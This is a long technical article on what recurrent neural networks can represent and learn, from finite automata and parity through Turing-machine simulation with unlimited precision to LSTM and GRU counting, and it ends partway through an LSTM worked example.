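# The expressive power of recurrent neural networks: what they can represent, what they can learn, and what this says about trusting them

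## Recurrent networks and what an expressiveness theorem claims

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step it combines the current item with its hidden state, a stored vector of numbers, to produce the hidden state for the next step. Because it repeats the same calculation at every step, a network with fixed weights can process sequences of any length. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) reviews applications including machine translation, image captioning and handwriting recognition.

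People were asking what a recurrent network can compute long before anyone had a practical way to train one. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a model of artificial neurons in 1943, and in 1956 the logician Stephen Kleene recast their networks as what computer scientists now call finite automata. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) traces the modern theory of regular languages to this work.

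The expressive power of a network architecture is the set of functions it can compute when its weights may take any values. A theorem that recurrent networks "can compute" some function is a claim about expressive power. It is usually not a claim about the networks people train, though it is easy to read as one.

### Networks, strings and automata

In symbols, a recurrent network starts from a fixed vector $h_0$ and computes

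$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the item at step $t$, $f$ is the update and $g$ is the readout, which turns the hidden state into an answer. In the simple version that Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, the update is $f(h, x) = \sigma(Vh + Wx + b)$. The matrices $V$ and $W$ and the vector $b$ hold the weights, and the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. Later designs have more elaborate updates but keep the same overall form.

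Theorists mostly study these networks on strings. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all strings over the alphabet $\Sigma$. A language here is any set of strings. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects every string outside it. Any yes-or-no question about strings defines a language, which consists of the strings for which the answer is yes.

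A finite automaton is a simple machine of this kind. It has a finite set of states $Q$, including a start state, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state $\delta(q, a)$ when the machine is in state $q$ and reads the symbol $a$. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after the last symbol. The regular languages are those that some finite automaton recognises. Kleene proved that they are exactly the languages that regular expressions describe. The automaton's update rule $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, a_t)$ has the same form as the network's $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, but the automaton stores one of finitely many labels, whereas the network stores a vector of numbers.

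### Parity, worked in full

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. An automaton needs two states for it, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, switches state on every 1, stays in the same state on every 0, and accepts if it ends in Odd. On the string 1101 it moves to Odd, moves back to Even, stays in Even, and ends in Odd, so it correctly accepts the string, which has three 1s.

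To copy this automaton, a network has to compute the new parity from the old parity $p$ and the new symbol $x$. The new parity is the exclusive-or (XOR) of $p$ and $x$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This is a problem for a simple recurrent network because no single threshold unit computes XOR. Such a unit computes $H(ax + bp + c)$, where $H(z)$ is 1 when $z > 0$ and 0 otherwise. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) must give 0, so $c \le 0$ and $a + b + c \le 0$. The other two inputs must give 1, so $a + c > 0$ and $b + c > 0$. Adding these last two gives $a + b + 2c > 0$, hence $a + b + c > -c \ge 0$, which contradicts $a + b + c \le 0$.

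Two units get round the problem:

$$h_1' = H(x + h_1 - h_2 - 0.5), \qquad h_2' = H(x + h_1 - h_2 - 1.5),$$

with output $h_1' - h_2'$. The primes mark the new values, and both units start at 0. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ holds the parity of the string so far, so $x + h_1 - h_2$ is 0, 1 or 2. The new $h_1$ is 1 when this sum is 1 or 2, and the new $h_2$ is 1 only when it is 2. Their difference is therefore 1 exactly when the sum is 1, and that is XOR. On 1101 the run looks like this:

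| Symbol read | $x + h_1 - h_2$ | New $h_1$ | New $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The states (0, 0) and (1, 1) both stand for Even, (1, 0) stands for Odd, and (0, 1) never occurs. If the difference is right after one symbol, it is right after the next, so the network is correct on strings of any length. Grosse uses parity to teach recurrent networks in *CSC321 Lecture 14* because parity is hard for a shallow feedforward network, which takes in the whole input at once, while a recurrent network only needs to update a single bit.

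The method behind the two units is general. XOR needs a layer of thresholds followed by a linear layer, but an Elman update has only one layer. The linear part (here a subtraction) can wait until the next step, where it is absorbed into the matrix $V$. A chapter of university lecture notes, *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), uses this delay to prove a theorem it credits to Marvin Minsky: for every regular language there is a simple recurrent network with integer weights that recognises it. The construction has one unit for each pair of a state $q$ and a symbol $a$, which is 1 exactly when the automaton was in $q$ and has just read $a$. Summing the units whose pairs lead to a state $r$ gives 1 if the automaton is now in $r$ and 0 otherwise. The unit for $r$ and the next symbol adds this sum to the indicator of that symbol and checks whether both are 1. An automaton with $|Q|$ states needs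 $|Q| \cdot |\Sigma|$ units under this construction, give or take one for the start, so parity takes about four units, although two are enough.

### Two kinds of theorem

Minsky's theorem is a possibility result. Write $N_\theta$ for the function that an architecture computes with weights $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be some class of functions, such as the regular languages. A possibility result has the form

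$$\forall F \in \mathcal{C} \;\; \exists \theta \;\; \forall w \in \Sigma^*: \; N_\theta(w) = F(w).$$

For every function in the class, some weights compute it on all inputs. The order of the quantifiers matters, since one $\theta$ has to serve every string $w$, however long. A limit has the form

$$\forall \theta: \; N_\theta \in \mathcal{C}.$$

Whatever the weights, the function that the network computes lies in the class. Equivalently, no weights compute a function outside it.

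Training ends at some particular weights $\hat\theta$. A limit holds for all weights, so it holds for $\hat\theta$ however the network was trained. A possibility result guarantees only that some suitable $\theta^*$ exists. It gives no reason to think that $\hat\theta$ is $\theta^*$, or that the two compute the same function. A proof that an architecture can recognise every regular language is consistent with a thousand trained networks of that architecture all failing on parity.

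The literature often calls possibility results lower bounds (the architecture can do at least this much) and calls limits upper bounds. These labels are sometimes used inconsistently, so it is safer to go by the quantifiers. Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, clearly set out the for-every, there-exists form of a possibility result but call it an upper bound in the same sentence.

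Limits also bear more directly on trust. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) argue in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* that we have no grounds to believe a language model's answer to a problem outside its theoretical capabilities. This is roughly right, but the best-known limit on recurrent networks shows where the argument needs care.

### Fixed precision leaves finitely many states

If the hidden state is a vector of $d$ units, each stored in $p$ bits, it can take at most $(2^p)^d = 2^{dp}$ values. The next vector depends only on the current vector and the incoming symbol. We can therefore build a finite automaton whose states are the possible vectors, whose transition function is the update $f$, and whose accepting states are the vectors the readout accepts. This automaton accepts the same strings as the network, so every recurrent network of fixed size and fixed precision recognises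 a regular language, whatever its weights.

Cotterell and colleagues prove the threshold case, where $p = 1$ and the automaton has $2^d$ states. The counting argument doesn't depend on the form of $f$, so it also applies to more complicated updates, provided that $d$ counts every number the network carries from one step to the next. Together with Minsky's construction, it shows that threshold networks recognise exactly the regular languages.

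MAJORITY, the set of strings with strictly more 1s than 0s, is outside this class. A network with $S = 2^{dp}$ states can read $S + 1$ different strings made of no 1s, one 1, two 1s, and so on up to $S$ of them. Two of these strings, with $j < k$ ones, must leave the network in the same state. Adding $j$ zeros to both makes the first string tied but leaves the second with a majority of 1s, so the correct answers differ. The network gives both the same answer, so it is wrong on one of them, and both are shorter than $2S$ symbols.

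With ten one-bit units, $S$ is 1,024 and the error appears within 2,047 symbols. With a thousand units of 16 bits, $S$ is $2^{16000}$, and the proof does not establish an error in any string that could physically exist. The limit still holds, but we can predict almost nothing from it about inputs of ordinary length, because any language cut off at a maximum length is finite, and all finite languages are regular. "Outside the model's capabilities" here means that the network fails on at least one string, possibly an astronomically long one, so whether a limit matters in practice depends on how long the input must be before the network fails.

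The same count can also be an argument for recurrent networks. Lipton and colleagues point out that $N$ binary units can represent $2^N$ states, whereas a Markov model (a model that moves between explicitly listed states) needs a table with an entry for every pair of states. A recurrent network can therefore describe an enormous automaton very compactly.

### What a theorem has to fix

The exact match with the regular languages depends on details that are easy to miss in a theorem's headline. Any result of either kind must specify at least five such details.

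- The precision of the hidden state may be constant or may grow with the length $n$ of the input. Svete and colleagues distinguish constant precision, precision bounded by a multiple of $\log n$, and precision bounded by a multiple of $n$. About $\log_2 n$ bits are enough to hold a count up to $n$, and $n$ bits can hold a binary string itself.
- The activation function may or may not keep the units within bounds. Replace the threshold with the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, and a network with integer weights can recognise MAJORITY: one unit adds up the 1s, another adds up the 0s, and the readout compares them. The change of activation has let in a change of precision, since the two totals need more and more bits. Rational weights have a similar effect even with bounded units, as *Recurrent Neural Networks* notes, because infinitely many rational numbers fit between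 0 and 1.
- A network may take one step per symbol, which theorists call running in real time, or it may go on computing after the input ends. At fixed precision the extra steps add nothing. From its last state the network either reaches a verdict or falls into a loop, and the last state already determines which. With unlimited precision the extra steps matter enormously, and recurrent networks can then simulate any Turing machine.
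- The readout can decide the result too. Svete and colleagues study networks as language models, which assign probabilities to strings, and show that ReLU networks can match any distribution that a probabilistic finite automaton generates. With the usual softmax readout the match is only approximate, since softmax gives every string a positive probability and some automata give certain strings probability zero. A different readout, sparsemax, allows zeros and makes the match exact. Both results let precision grow in proportion to the length of the string.
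- The size of the network may stay fixed for all inputs, or it may grow with the length of the input or the accuracy required. If it may grow, there is a different network for each length, and the claim is much weaker than the quantifiers above suggest.

The last of these does most of the work in a theorem that people often cite for the power of recurrent networks.

### Approximation over a bounded time span

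In *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators*, Schäfer and Zimmermann (2006) consider systems with a hidden state $s_t$, an input $u_t$ and an output $y_t$, governed by $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, u_t)$ and $y_t = h(s_t)$. They prove that a recurrent network with a sigmoid activation (a smooth, bounded, S-shaped function) can approximate any such system to any desired accuracy for $t = 1, \ldots, T$.

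The proof starts from the classical theorem that a feedforward network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Applying this theorem to $g$ turns one step of the system into a layer of sigmoid units followed by a linear layer. The proof then moves the linear layer into the next step, as with the subtraction in the parity network. Because the new hidden state consists of the sigmoid units, it may have many more dimensions than the original system's state. Another block of units approximates the output function $h$. Schäfer and Zimmermann state the theorem for any measurable $g$, which includes functions with jumps, but their proof needs an error bound that holds at every point at once. The feedforward theorem gives such a bound only for continuous functions, so it is safer to read the result as covering only continuous $g$.

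The finite $T$ is essential to the argument. Suppose each step of the network is off by at most $\delta$, and the system can stretch an existing error by a factor of up to $L$ per step. The error $e_t$ then satisfies $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \delta$, and starting from zero it can reach

$$\delta\,(1 + L + \cdots + L^{T-1}) = \delta\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

after $T$ steps. For $L = 2$ and $T = 20$ the factor is about a million, so keeping the final error under 0.1 takes one-step accuracy of about one ten-millionth. At $T = 40$ it takes about one ten-trillionth. Since $T$ is known in advance, one can always pick a $\delta$ that is small enough and a network large enough to achieve it. For a longer time span one has to pick again. In quantifiers, the theorem has the form "for every $T$ and every error tolerance there exist weights", and parity had "there exist weights for every length".

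In *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bishop (2022) separates single-step accuracy from accuracy over a whole trajectory. He proves that one network can stay accurate forever if the system is contractive on average, so that two copies with different starting points and the same inputs draw together exponentially fast. With $L = 1/2$, for example, the sum above never exceeds $2\delta$, however long the run. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Universal Approximation of Bayesian Filters* (2022) gives the same two kinds of result for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy observations. Its general theorem covers a finite time span with a network whose size grows with that span, and a second result removes the dependence on time for a particular class of models.

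Parity fails the contraction condition because two copies of the automaton, one started in Even and the other in Odd, will stay in different states forever when given the same string. The two-unit network still computes parity reliably because its thresholds remove small errors at every step. If the carried value $h_1 - h_2$ were off by less than 0.5, the sum would still fall on the correct side of both thresholds, and the next state would be exactly right.

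The measure of error also matters. Hammer (1999), in *Approximation Capabilities of Folding Networks*, studied a generalisation of recurrent networks that takes trees as well as sequences as input. These networks can approximate any measurable function "in probability", meaning that the error is small except on a set of inputs with small total probability. Approximation with small error on every input is in general impossible. The two results are compatible because, under any fixed distribution over finite inputs, very large inputs have little total probability, so a network can fail on all of them and still be a good approximation in probability.

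### From existence to learning

Whether training will produce a network that computes parity depends on whether suitable weights exist, whether the training data rule out other functions, whether the optimiser finds the weights, and whether the network still computes parity on strings longer than any in training.

Expressiveness theorems address only whether a network exists that does the task correctly at all input lengths. For threshold networks, such a network can be constructed. For some types of linear recurrent network with diagonal updates, none exists, so training cannot produce one.

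Suppose a network is trained on all 2,047 binary strings of up to ten symbols, including the empty string, each labelled with its parity. Parity fits these data perfectly, but so does the function that equals parity up to length ten and is 0 for longer strings. That function is also regular, so by Minsky's construction a somewhat larger network of the same type can compute it, and nothing in the data favours one function over the other. Merrill makes the point more generally with automata. For any finite sample, one can build an automaton that stores the examples in a tree of prefixes, and it will be right on the sample but useless on other strings. A natural remedy is to look for the smallest automaton that fits, but that problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Greater expressive power makes the ambiguity worse because more functions fit the data. Lipton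 and colleagues compare recurrent networks with the C programming language, which can express any program but is not regarded as a solution to machine learning. Hammer and Tiño recall in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* that, for standard recurrent networks with unlimited precision and arbitrary inputs, no single number of examples is enough for every distribution of the data.

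The optimiser can fail even when the data are ample. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the error. A threshold function is flat except at its jump, so the gradient for the weights of the parity network is almost always zero, and gradient descent leaves them unchanged. In practice people restore the gradient by training smooth units such as $1/(1 + e^{-kz})$, which come close to thresholds when $k$ is large. Even then, Lipton and colleagues note that the error surface of a neural network is not convex and that reaching its lowest point is not guaranteed.

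There is still some evidence that the existence of suitable weights is connected to whether training finds them. Merrill considers "saturated" networks, the limit in which all the weights grow very large and smooth units turn into thresholds. He conjectures that this limit captures the most stable or learnable behaviour, and reports that the capacity of the saturated network often predicts which formal-language tasks trained networks learn. If this pattern is reliable, a proof that threshold-like networks can represent something is also some evidence about what training will achieve. That connection would be empirical, though, so exceptions to it would not refute any theorem.

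A trained network can fail on longer inputs even when it is close to a correct construction. The two-unit parity network works at every length because its thresholds remove small errors. A trained network with smooth units may remove them only partly, or not at all. If each step added an error of 0.01 in the same direction and nothing removed it, the carried value would reach the midpoint between Even and Odd after 50 steps. Such a network could classify every training string of 40 symbols correctly and still be wrong on strings of 60.

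## Simulating a Turing machine with unlimited precision

A recurrent network of fixed size and precision has finitely many states, so it can do no more than a finite automaton. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that if the numbers in the hidden state can have as many digits as the computation needs, about a thousand units are enough to run any computer program.

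The Turing machine gives "any computer program" a precise meaning. A Turing machine is a finite automaton with a tape, which is an endless row of cells that each hold a symbol. At each step the machine reads the symbol in the cell under its head. Depending on that symbol and its current state, it writes a symbol in the cell, moves the head one cell left or right, and changes state. It stops when it reaches a halting state, and the tape then holds its output. A function is computable if some Turing machine computes it, and computer scientists generally accept that this includes every function an algorithm can compute. A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and simulates that machine. A network that simulates a universal machine can therefore compute every computable function with one fixed set of weights, taking the program as part of its input.

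Jordan Pollack had described a universal network in 1987, but its units multiplied their inputs together as well as adding them, and he conjectured that the multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing computability with neural nets*, showed that it was not, using a universal network with fewer than 100,000 units. Their encoding of the tape made the network exponentially slower than the machine it simulated. The 1992 paper has a better encoding.

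### A stack in a single number

The units in the construction apply the clipped linear function $s$, where $s(z)$ is 0 for $z < 0$, $z$ for $0 \le z \le 1$, and 1 for $z > 1$. The basic component is a stack, a list in which only the top item is accessible. Pushing puts a new item on top, and popping removes the top item. A stack of bits $b_1, b_2, \ldots, b_k$, with $b_1$ on top, becomes the number

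$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2b_i + 1}{4^i}.$$

In base 4 this is a fraction in which the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 stands for the bit 1. An empty stack is the number 0. The stack operations are then simple arithmetic:

- the top bit is $s(4q - 2)$;
- pushing $b$ replaces $q$ with $q/4 + (2b+1)/4$;
- popping replaces $q$ with $4q - (2\,\text{top} + 1)$;
- $s(4q)$ is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise.

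For the stack 1, 0, 1 we get $q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64$. Popping it three times goes as follows:

| Operation | Stack, top first | $q$ | $4q - 2$ | Top bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1, 0, 1 | 55/64 | 23/16 | 1 |
| pop | 0, 1 | 7/16 | −1/4 | 0 |
| pop | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| pop | (empty) | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The emptiness test is necessary because an empty stack gives the same top bit as a stack with 0 on top, as the last row shows. Pushing a popped bit back restores the stack's previous value, so pushing 1 onto 7/16 gives $7/64 + 3/4 = 55/64$ again.

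The stack is written as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Every non-empty stack with 0 on top then lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and every stack with 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1. The gap is at least 1/4 however long the stack is, so a function with a slope of 4 can rise from 0 to 1 across it. Ordinary binary fractions would not work, because the stack 1 would be 0.1 and the stack 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 would be 0.01111, which is only 1/32 smaller. With longer stacks this gap shrinks towards zero, and no fixed continuous function can rise from 0 to 1 across it.

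### From two stacks to a machine

Two stacks can store a Turing machine's tape. One holds the cells to the left of the head, with the nearest cell on top. The other holds the cell under the head and everything to its right, with the cell under the head on top. Suppose the tape is 1 0 1 1 0 and the head is on the middle cell. From top to bottom, the left stack contains 0 and 1, encoded as 7/16, and the right stack contains 1, 1 and 0, encoded as 61/64. To write a 0 and move right, the machine pops the right stack, which leaves 13/16, and pushes a 0 onto the left stack, which gives 23/64. Each move changes only the tops of the stacks, so it takes the same few operations however long the tape is.

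The machine's control is a finite automaton, and the network can represent it with one unit per state, much as in Minsky's construction. The difficulty is getting the control to choose what happens to the stacks. If a control bit $c$ is 1 when the machine should pop, the obvious formula multiplies $c$ by the popped value, and a recurrent network of this type can only add. Siegelmann and Sontag get round this with an identity that holds whenever $c$ is 0 or 1 and $q$ is between 0 and 1:

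$$c\,q = s(q + c - 1).$$

The right side is $s(q) = q$ when $c = 1$ and $s(q - 1) = 0$ when $c = 0$. The network can therefore compute all four possible results for a stack (leave it alone, push 0, push 1, pop), set three of them to zero and add them up. A similar formula gives the control bits, because $s(l_1 + \cdots + l_k - k + 1)$ is 1 exactly when all the bits $l_1, \ldots, l_k$ are 1. Together, these formulas show that Pollack's conjecture was false.

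These formulas are nested, and the network takes one update to compute each layer of $s$. The 1992 version needs four updates for each step of the Turing machine, plus a small counter to mark every fourth update, when the stored state is valid. Five more units load the input by pushing each bit onto a stack as it arrives, then passing the finished stack to the rest of the network.

The 1992 network has 1,058 units. Siegelmann and Sontag reduced this to 886 in the 1995 journal version. Siegelmann (1993) explains the smaller count in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*. She starts from a universal machine with two stacks and 84 control states. Each stack can be empty, have 0 on top or have 1 on top, so two stacks give nine combinations. One unit for each combination of stack readings and control state makes $9 \times 84 = 756$. Adding 84 units for the states, 14 for each stack and two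 for the start state gives 870. Another 16 units handle input and output, for a total of 886.

The arithmetic behind the 886 units is right, but the total is for a network that needs two updates per machine step. The abstract of the journal version mentions the 886 units in the same sentence as a real-time simulation, which needs only one update per step, so it is easy to mistake the two networks for one. In her thesis, Siegelmann constructs the real-time network separately. The general formula for that network allows for about 52,500 detecting units on the same machine, although she notes that not all are needed. The theorem does not depend on either figure, and she calls 886 a very conservative estimate.

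### The price of each stored bit

The weights in this construction are simple rational numbers. Siegelmann observes that fractions with denominators up to 4 and numerators between −4 and 8 are enough for a simulation that takes time proportional to the machine's. But the weights can't all be integers. With integer weights and a starting state of zero, every unit stays at 0 or 1, and she proves that such networks recognise exactly the regular languages. A weight of 1/4 lets the network store more and more digits in one unit.

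The network's unbounded memory therefore comes entirely from the precision of its hidden state. Each stored bit takes up one base-4 digit, or two binary digits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has a 24-bit significand (the part that holds its digits), so it can hold a stack of at most 12 bits. If the network pushes a thirteenth, rounding corrupts the bit at the bottom. Two stacks make a tape of 24 cells, but the whole input arrives on one stack, so even a 13-bit input is too long. The network's 886 units have 28,352 bits in total at this precision, and the construction leaves nearly all of them unused.

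Small errors are also more dangerous than in the parity network, where the carried value had only two correct settings and thresholds could restore it. Every digit of a stack carries information, so rounding can't remove the error. Each pop multiplies any error by 4, so to read a bit that lies under twenty others, the network has to start with an error below about $4^{-20}$, or one part in a trillion. Siegelmann claims a weak kind of robustness, in that for any finite period, small enough changes to the network leave the computation intact. How small they must be depends on the length of the period, as with the approximation theorem of Schäfer and Zimmermann.

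The proof also assumes unlimited time. After the last input symbol, the network keeps updating for as long as the simulated machine runs. In practice, networks usually make a fixed number of updates per symbol, and under that limit even unlimited precision does not make them universal. Siegelmann notes that a Turing machine can simulate a network with rational weights with only a polynomial slowdown. A network limited in this way therefore computes only what a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time, which excludes many computable functions.

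### Real weights and noise

If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, the network can do more than any Turing machine. Given a list of all binary strings in order of length, a single weight can encode any language, with its $i$th digit recording whether the $i$th string belongs to the language. The network copies this weight into its state and pops digits until it reaches the one for its input. This takes exponentially many steps, because there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$. But it works for every language, including the set of programs that eventually halt, which no Turing machine can decide.

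*Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) shows that networks with real weights can do less when limited to polynomial time, recognising exactly the languages in P/poly. These are the languages that polynomial-size logic circuits can decide, using a different circuit for each input length, even if no algorithm can produce the circuits. The network stores descriptions of all the circuits in one weight and reads the one it needs. Siegelmann's thesis adds that almost every language still takes exponential time.

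The extra power comes entirely from the weight, which contains the answers before the computation begins. If an algorithm could print the weight's digits, a Turing machine could use them too, and the network would lose its advantage. So no training algorithm running on a computer could produce such a weight, except by copying it from data that already contained the uncomputable information. Siegelmann offers the model as an account of analog computation, in which physical constants such as resistances might have uncomputable values that affect a system's behaviour in the long run.

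Physical systems are also noisy. Maass and Orponen (1996) proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce analog models to the power of finite automata. Roughly, noise leaves a unit between 0 and 1 with only finitely many distinguishable values, so the distant digits of a stack are lost.

Some kinds of noise reduce the power further. Maass and Sontag's *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize arbitrary regular languages* shows that if the noise is Gaussian, or can otherwise reach a large enough part of the state space, the network cannot even recognise the language of strings that begin with 0. If two strings differ only in their first symbol, then at every later step there is some chance that noise carries both runs of the network to the same state, after which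 nothing distinguishes them. If that chance is at least 1% per step, the two probabilities of acceptance differ by less than 0.7 percentage points after 500 steps. Such a network can rely only on a bounded number of recent symbols, so it cannot recognise parity either.

This limit needs the same caution as the one from counting states. The two-unit parity network fails only if noise moves its carried value by at least 0.5. If that noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05, the chance of this happening at each step is below 1 in $10^{22}$. The theorem still applies to this network, but the network would become unreliable only on extremely long strings. A stack stored in one number has no such margin, because its deeper digits contribute less to that number than the noise does, even at the first step.

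### Putting the tape outside the numbers

Stephen Chung and Hava Siegelmann proved in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) that networks with bounded precision are universal if their memory can grow. Each unit holds a fixed number of bits, and the network adds units as its stacks get longer. This is consistent with the limit on fixed-precision networks, which applies when the number of units is also fixed.

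The preprint *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) reaches a similar conclusion with a different design. A controller with finitely many states moves a set of counters and looks up what it recorded when a counter last had its current value. The controller can read only this record, not the counter's value. If the counters are unbounded and the machine can take steps without input, it can simulate every Turing machine, because a counter can serve as the position of a head on a tape.

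### Models that must emit a symbol at every step

A language model assigns probabilities to strings, so showing that it accepts the right strings is not enough to establish what it can represent. It also normally produces one symbol per step, which leaves no obvious time for extra computation between symbols. *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2023) adapts the theorem to language models, keeping rational weights and unlimited precision.

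Nowak and colleagues first let the model emit an empty symbol, which adds nothing to the text but gives the model an extra step. Every such model is equivalent to a probabilistic two-stack machine, and hence to a probabilistic Turing machine, which makes some of its moves at random. An ordinary language model is the special case in which the empty symbol has probability zero, so this upper bound applies to ordinary models too. Conversely, a model with empty symbols can match any two-stack machine whose next move is determined by its current configuration and the symbol it emits. Nowak and colleagues leave open whether one kind of empty symbol is enough to match all probabilistic Turing machines.

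Without empty symbols, the model can provably match any probabilistic Turing machine that emits a symbol at every step and satisfies the same condition on its moves. This is only a lower bound. These machines are strictly weaker than the ones in the upper bound, and where the exact power of ordinary recurrent language models lies between the two is unknown. Even the lower bound allows the model a little extra time, because the construction takes several recurrent updates for each move of the machine.

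### The theorem and trained networks

Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem is most valuable for showing that additive updates do not in themselves stop a recurrent network from computing every computable function. According to Siegelmann, Pollack's conjecture that universality requires multiplicative connections was widely accepted for a time and was the main motivation for building networks with them. If additive networks cannot do some computable task, the reason must be something else, such as precision, the number of steps or the training. Universality also makes some general questions about these networks undecidable.

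A defender can add that every theory of computation idealises, and that programmers sensibly think of a laptop as a Turing machine even though it has finitely many states. Nowak and colleagues similarly argue that rational arithmetic is a reasonable approximation, because even a small network can have a very large number of states. This seems only half right, because the update must also be able to use those states as a tape, and in the 1992 construction it mostly can't. A longer tape in this network also requires arithmetic with more digits, whereas a laptop can run the same program after someone installs more memory. The laptop comparison fits the networks with growing memory much better.

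The theorem tells us little about trained networks. It proves only that the simulation is possible, and Nowak and colleagues say explicitly that they do not suggest trained networks work this way. The construction also seems hard to learn by gradient descent. Each pop multiplies the gradient by 4, so twenty pops multiply it by about a trillion, while any unit clipped at 0 or 1 passes back no gradient. This argument applies only to this construction, and training might find another way to store a stack.

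Trained networks show little sign of having learned to store an unbounded tape. He and Wu cite experiments in which LSTMs, a widely used kind of recurrent network, were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and then failed on strings of 41 to 500, even when the task was only to duplicate the string. Their own machine was trained on strings of at most five symbols and, once they had enlarged its counters, reversed a string of a million symbols without error. However, they built its memory by hand and trained only the finite controller, so the machine did not have to learn how to store an unbounded tape.

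## Counting with limited precision: the LSTM and the GRU

A machine that can only count has more memory than a finite automaton, whose memory is fixed, and less than a Turing machine, whose tape never runs out. Its memory grows with the input, but very slowly, since counting to a million takes only about 20 bits. Whether a recurrent network can count depends on the details of its update. The LSTM and the GRU differ in this respect, though practitioners often treated them as nearly equivalent.

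### Adding and averaging

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997. It carries two vectors from one step to the next, a cell state $c_t$ and an output $h_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f), & i_t &= \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i),\\
o_t &= \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o), & \tilde c_t &= \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c),\\
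c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, & h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell the network keeps, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the candidate $\tilde c_t$ it adds, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives.

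The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, has only one vector and two gates:

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W^z x_t + U^z h_{t-1} + b^z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W^r x_t + U^r h_{t-1} + b^r),\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W^h x_t + U^h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b^h),\\
h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde h_t.
\end{aligned}$$

A gate saturates when its input is so large, positive or negative, that its value is practically 1 or 0. A saturated LSTM cell can do four useful things:

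- add 1, if $f = i = 1$ and $\tilde c = 1$;
- subtract 1, if $f = i = 1$ and $\tilde c = -1$;
- keep its value, if $f = 1$ and $i = 0$;
- return to 0, if $f = i = 0$.

The GRU can't add in this way because its two weights, $z$ and $1 - z$, sum to 1. It can keep the old value, replace it with the candidate, or take a weighted average of the two. An average of two numbers between −1 and 1 is also between −1 and 1, so the state never leaves that interval. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) proves that, with saturated gates, a GRU unit that starts at 0 can only take the values −1, 0 and 1.

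### A counter machine inside an LSTM

A counter machine is a finite automaton with a fixed number of counters, each holding an integer. At each step it reads a symbol, changes state, and updates each counter by adding 1, subtracting 1, resetting it or leaving it unchanged. It can test whether a counter is 0 but cannot otherwise read its value. Given unlimited time, such a machine needs only two counters to be Turing-complete, but *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) stresses that counter machines are much weaker when they take only one step per symbol.

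The standard example is the language $a^n b^n$, the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No finite automaton recognises it, because the automaton would need a different state for every possible number of a's. A counter machine adds 1 for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and uses its finite states to check that no a comes after a b.

An LSTM can do this with three cells whose output gates stay at 1. The first cell is the counter. The second changes to 1 at the first b and keeps that value. The third adds 1 whenever an a arrives while the second is at 1, so it counts misplaced a's. On aaabbb the cells take these values:

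| Symbol read | $\tilde c$ for counter | Counter | tanh(counter) | b seen | Misplaced a's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 2 | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

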